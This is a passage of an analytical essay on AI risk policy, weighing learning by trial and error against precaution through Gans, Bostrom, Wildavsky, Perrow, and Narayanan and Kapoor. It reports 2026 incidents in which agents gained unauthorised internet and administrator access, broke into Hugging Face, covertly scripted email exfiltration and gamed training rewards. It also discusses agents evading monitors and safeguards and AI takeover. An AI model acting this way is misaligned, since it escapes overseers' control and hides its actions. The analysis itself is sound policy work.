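People have learned nothing if nobody uses AI ($x_1 = 0$), and they know it is safe if everyone uses it and no harm appears. Gans models lab learning by replacing $x_1$ in this formula with a fixed number that does not depend on use. The two models differ mainly in this assumption.

The table shows what share of uses a government should allow in the first period, with the same benefit, damage and discount as before and no growth. The last column assumes that a lab will certainly reveal any harm by the second period. The results follow from Gans's expressions for the expected payoff. Two of the solutions printed in his 2024 draft contain algebraic slips.

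| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning by use, can be undone | Learning by use, cannot be undone | Lab learning, cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | None |
| 26% | None | All | 47% | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None |

At 26%, a government that could learn nothing would keep AI out, because the expected damage is slightly greater than the benefit. If the government can learn only from use, and that use can be reversed, it should allow AI everywhere, accepting a small expected loss now for the chance to benefit from a safe technology later. If the use cannot be reversed, it should allow about half of the possible uses. If a lab can find out whether AI is safe, the government should wait for the result.

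### The cost of waiting

Delay also deprives people of AI's benefits. In the example with a 10% chance of harm, waiting a year gives up an expected benefit of 0.6 for each use. Gans cites studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Delay can therefore lead to deaths too, which are easy to overlook because nobody can say who would have survived.

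Whether it is better to wait or to learn from use depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution seems stronger for harms like the agent break-ins of 2026. Companies learned about these mostly from their own tests, without putting the agents into wide use. The victims could not undo what had happened, and new models are quickly becoming more capable. Gans's argument for learning from use better fits AI's effects on schools or public debate, which researchers can hardly study without people using AI.

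But Gans makes learning from use look easier than it often is. In his model, any harm that comes to light does so by the end of the first period, and the absence of bad news is always reassuring. Thalidomide's effects took nearly eight months to appear, and for a long time OpenAI did not check ChatGPT conversations for signs of psychological distress. If nobody is looking for harm, a period without bad news is weak evidence of safety.

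People can also sometimes learn without wide use. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs and developers need 30 days to correct the fault. If the agent runs a million times a day, the failure will probably appear within hours and then happen about 300 times before the fix is ready. With 1% of that use, the failure will take about ten days to appear but will then happen only about three times before the fix. The other 99% of users must wait longer for the agent, but that is a small drawback if the failure is serious.

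In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause. These experiments work less well for effects that depend on how many people use AI, such as a whole industry hiring fewer beginners. Gans suggests preparing for such harms before anyone knows whether they will occur, for example by investing in education, social security and defences against cyberattacks.

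## Does learning from accidents fail if the first one is too large?

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. Some researchers think that an AI system could cause a disaster that nobody recovers from, and that the failures of earlier systems would not prepare people for it. Others expect smaller failures to come first, and think that trying to rule out every disaster in advance would prevent people from learning how to be safer.

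### The case against relying on trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the basic argument in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global but *endurable*, because humanity could eventually rebuild. An *existential risk* threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin most of its potential. Bostrom writes of such risks, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to foresee the danger and commit resources to preventing it. He adds that their instincts may mislead them, because they learned to handle danger by living through car crashes, epidemics and wars, which always left survivors.

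His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they relied on calculations, which were right. But in 1954 American weapon designers calculated that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would yield about six megatons, and it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Calculation may be the only way to assess some dangers, but it can be wrong.

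Nobody can learn from extinction, but Bostrom's argument leaves open whether people could learn enough from smaller failures to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to answer this question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can test and correct their methods only before AI is able to overpower humanity, but the methods have to work afterward, on the first attempt. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach once it is in space.

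Lessons from weaker AI may not carry over to stronger AI. A weak system may obey only because it can't disobey successfully, while a stronger one will have more options. A system that recognises tests may behave well until they end. Methods of supervision can also stop working. In Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, warns that although those agents reasoned in ordinary language, later ones may not. People who catch misbehaviour by reading an agent's reasoning would then need another method.

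Together, these claims make the following argument:

1. People can learn from a disaster only if they survive it and can still change course.
2. An AI system able to overpower its makers could cause a disaster that does not meet this condition.
3. The failures of weaker systems do not reliably show whether such a system would be safe.
4. Developers therefore cannot rely on trial and error to make it safe, and need good evidence that it is safe before they build it.

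The sociologist Steve Fuller doubts that such a disaster is possible. Writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he argues that people are not powerful enough to create something that would annihilate humanity, but are strong enough to recover from their mistakes. He thinks a disaster that kills much of humanity but leaves survivors is much more likely. His argument is less reassuring if the survivors no longer control the technology that harmed them, because they could not then use what they had learned.

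### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky argued against the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against harm, which he called "trial without error". Nobody can give such a guarantee, so the demand prevents most trials and everything people would have learned from them.

Wildavsky thought that dangers and benefits usually come together. A vaccine that harms a few people may protect thousands, so banning it would prevent a visible harm but cause a larger one that is harder to see. He also argued that wealth makes people safer. Earthquakes of the same strength usually kill fewer people in rich countries than in poor ones, because rich countries have sturdier buildings and better hospitals. A safety rule that makes a country much poorer can therefore cause deaths.

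He usually preferred *resilience*, the ability to cope with harm and recover from it, to anticipation. Money spent on preventing a predicted danger is wasted if the prediction is wrong, whereas knowledge, wealth and spare capacity help with dangers nobody predicted. He accepted anticipation when people could predict a danger well and knew how to prevent it.

Wildavsky's defence of trial and error depends on errors staying small. He thought societies should accept small dangers to avoid larger ones, with many people trying different things so that one person's mistake could warn the rest. A single AI model that hundreds of millions of people start using within days does not fit this description. Wealth also cannot help people who do not survive an accident. Wildavsky's argument is a good reason not to treat every new technology as a threat to humanity, but it does not show how to handle a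 technology that does threaten humanity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a similar argument for building more powerful AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Stronger models could help to find and repair weaknesses in software. But relying on them for defence makes sense only if they are trustworthy, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can establish this.

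### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to have time to learn. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because companies must build products and people must change how they work. They cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

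Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are costly. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures will keep bad systems away from important decisions. For example, if someone asks a robot to get paperclips quickly and it steals them, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

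They call catastrophic *misalignment* (advanced AI causing a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions) a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a policy of resilience, which for them includes preparing before any harm occurs. Governments could fund research on risks, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports and help hospitals and power companies defend their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies. If everyone depended on the same few models, one weakness could affect everyone, and the restriction might fail if someone stole or leaked a model.

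The agent incidents of 2026 exposed a weakness in this account. People can keep bad systems away from important decisions only if they control what the systems can reach, but OpenAI's agents gained internet access and administrator control that nobody had granted. This happened during training and testing, when slow adoption offers no protection.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They had already acknowledged, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that attackers can misuse AI before the rest of the economy adopts it.

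But they think the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, because the agents' behaviour was discovered while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, although controlling more capable agents will require new research. They now call for urgent action, including making AI companies liable for what their agents do. They would put extra money into controlling agents from outside ahead of alignment, the attempt to give AI the right aims.

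It is hard to know how well the incidents support the hypothesis, because agents that hid their actions well are less likely to have been found. Even clumsy behaviour sometimes went unnoticed for months. The incidents show that some misbehaviour appeared before agents could do catastrophic damage, which gave developers a chance to respond, but the most dangerous kinds may not appear that early.

Other critics doubt that AI will have the limits Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In 2025, the two predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Their confidence in human control rests partly on such limits, but *AI is not normal technology* (2026) says these predictions are already false or soon will be. The prediction about persuasion is hard to settle, though, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already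 dismissed tests in which people gave up little by agreeing, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity.

### Do small failures share causes with large ones?

Learning from small failures can prevent a disaster only if the two have causes in common. Suppose a share $s$ of the risk of disaster comes from causes that also produce small incidents, and people manage to remove a share $f$ of those causes. The fraction of the original risk that remains is

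$$1 - sf$$

Removing 90% of these causes eliminates 81% of the risk if $s$ is 0.9, but only 18% if $s$ is 0.2. Small incidents could fall by 90% in both cases, so people could not tell from the incident record alone how much danger remained.

Safety managers have long disagreed about how much small accidents reveal. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. His ratio described accidents of the same kind, but many managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents of any sort. A worker who nearly falls from a ladder learns something about fatal falls, but very little about explosions.

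BP's Texas City refinery showed the danger of counting the wrong accidents. In March 2005 workers overfilled a tower there, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. A better warning was that flammable vapour had escaped at least eight times in the previous decade from the kind of venting system involved in the explosion, but the injury rate left out these releases because nobody was hurt.

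Statistical studies give mixed results on whether less serious accidents predict fatal ones. In a 2018 study of 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mining sites, Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore found that sites with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death later. But Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. Chance may explain part of this result because fatal crashes are so rare, and careful airlines may also report more incidents. In either industry, comparing how minor accidents happened is more informative than counting them.

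Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains why a disaster may have no smaller version. Some systems have *interactive complexity*, meaning their parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect. Some are also *tightly coupled*, so one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to intervene. In a system with both properties, several minor faults can combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

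People may know every fault in a system without having seen the dangerous combination of them. Fifty minor faults can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Perrow therefore doubted that experience and extra safety devices could make every technology acceptable, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Perrow's main example, the Three Mile Island accident, is also evidence for the other side. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. The manufacturer already had a warning to pass on from the similar event at Davis-Besse. Complexity may make some accidents impossible to foresee, but companies can also blame it for accidents they had good reason to expect.

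Groups of AI agents have both of Perrow's properties. The agents can exchange thousands of messages and act on them before people can read them. The Hugging Face break-in combined an unauthorised way to communicate, a route to the internet and tasks the agents could not solve. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that people should welcome such incidents as warnings. But OpenAI had already seen several of the faults separately, so the break-in was partly foreseeable. To the extent that it was a normal accident, it is a weaker guide to the next one, which may involve a different combination of faults.

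Agents also differ from the equipment Perrow studied because they can look for weaknesses. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, at random and independently, all three will fail together only one time in a million. An agent that keeps trying until it gets past one safeguard, and then works on the next, is much more likely to get past all three. Developers who learn how often safeguards fail under weak agents may therefore greatly overestimate how well those safeguards will hold against strong agents.

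### What kind of warning did the 2026 incidents give?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. In response, companies paused some of their work and the US government issued new guidance. But people can respond strongly to an incident without having found its cause.

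Experts still disagree about the cause. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe the debate, security specialists mostly blame missing precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly blame the agents' tendencies. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) want investigators to examine how the company designed the agents' environment and what its managers decided. They warn that an investigation focused on the model's behaviour could provide the company's legal defence.

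All three explanations can be partly true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic eventually blamed both its containment and its models' behaviour. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) adds that the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and ways to earn rewards by cheating. If a company improves only its containment, the remaining fault might not reappear until a model is strong enough to escape.

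Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

To show that they have found an underlying fault, engineers should be able to reproduce the failure, remove it by changing the suspected cause, and predict where else it will occur. Engineers reproduced the Comet's failure by testing it in a water tank, and could then design a stronger cabin. Anthropic's experiments with recorded runs were a step toward this, but AI developers cannot yet reliably predict which new failures a change in training will cause.

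Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI was unsure of the cause but thought it might be training models to resist prompt injection. If so, an attempt to fix one weakness helped create another.

Older computer incidents suggest that a warning can improve people's response without removing the cause. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, which a bug made far more disruptive than he intended. It reached about 6,000 computers, or roughly 10% of the internet. Within weeks the US government had funded a team to coordinate responses to such emergencies. But one of the flaws the worm exploited was a program that accepted more data than it had room for, and more than 14 years later the Slammer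 worm exploited the same type of mistake in another program.

### Bounded harm, hidden harm and harm without recovery

Wildavsky's argument works best for *bounded harms*, which affect a limited number of people and leave the rest able to respond, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files or books the wrong flight. Demanding proof that such errors will never happen would burden people heavily and teach them little. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suggest. This seems right for bounded harms. Companies should still compensate people harmed by their experiments, and stop a trial when the harm grows faster than they can repair it.

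Neither Wildavsky nor Bostrom offers a complete answer to harms that accumulate unnoticed. People survive these harms, at least at first, but cannot correct an error they have not seen. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that current agents are too unreliable for a sudden takeover. He worries more that people will rebuild their work around AI to make it reliable. Unreliability may offer less protection when there are many agents. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of breaking into a system and a 1% chance of being caught, at least one would almost certainly break in, and at least one would almost certainly be caught and expose the group.

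Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, gradual harms such as growing inequality and the decline of a free press matter more than a sudden takeover. In a later guide, AI as Normal Technology, they say they should have been clearer about the value of resilience against such diffuse harms. But resilience requires people to know that something is wrong. The best preparation is to measure conditions before AI becomes widespread, so that later changes stand out. Otherwise a gradual harm can become permanent, as skills disappear and institutions come to depend on the system causing it.

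For *harms without recovery*, Bostrom is right that people cannot wait for the error and then learn from it. Past survival is also a poor guide. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of such a disaster, the chance of at least one in 50 generations would be about 40%. Yet anyone who looked back would find a clean record, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to look back. Smaller failures can still help people anticipate the danger, but developers need evidence that the lessons apply to the stronger system. Resilience also helps if people build it beforehand. A power station that can run without the internet is useful whether an attack comes from a criminal or an AI system.

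The disagreement over whether AI could put people in that position is mainly about facts. The parties differ on how much more capable each new model will be than the last, whether a dangerous tendency will appear early, and whether AI can gain power that people do not give it. Evidence could narrow these disagreements. The case for learning gradually would become stronger if developers repeatedly used weaker models to predict correctly how stronger ones would fail, though past success could not guarantee that the next prediction would be right. If new models kept failing in unexpected ways or hid their failures better, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would become more convincing.

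Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose that waiting a year before building a powerful system would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction but delay cures that would have saved a million people. Someone who counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today would expect waiting to save about 800,000 lives, fewer than the cures would, and so would build it now, but someone who also gives weight to future generations, as Bostrom suggests, could reasonably wait. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom's classification ranks disasters that cause mass suffering below those that end humanity.

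People also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should avoid restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they do not think anyone can calculate a meaningful probability of an AI catastrophe. A person who might be killed by someone else's experiment could reply that the experimenter should justify the risk first, even if nobody can put a number on it.
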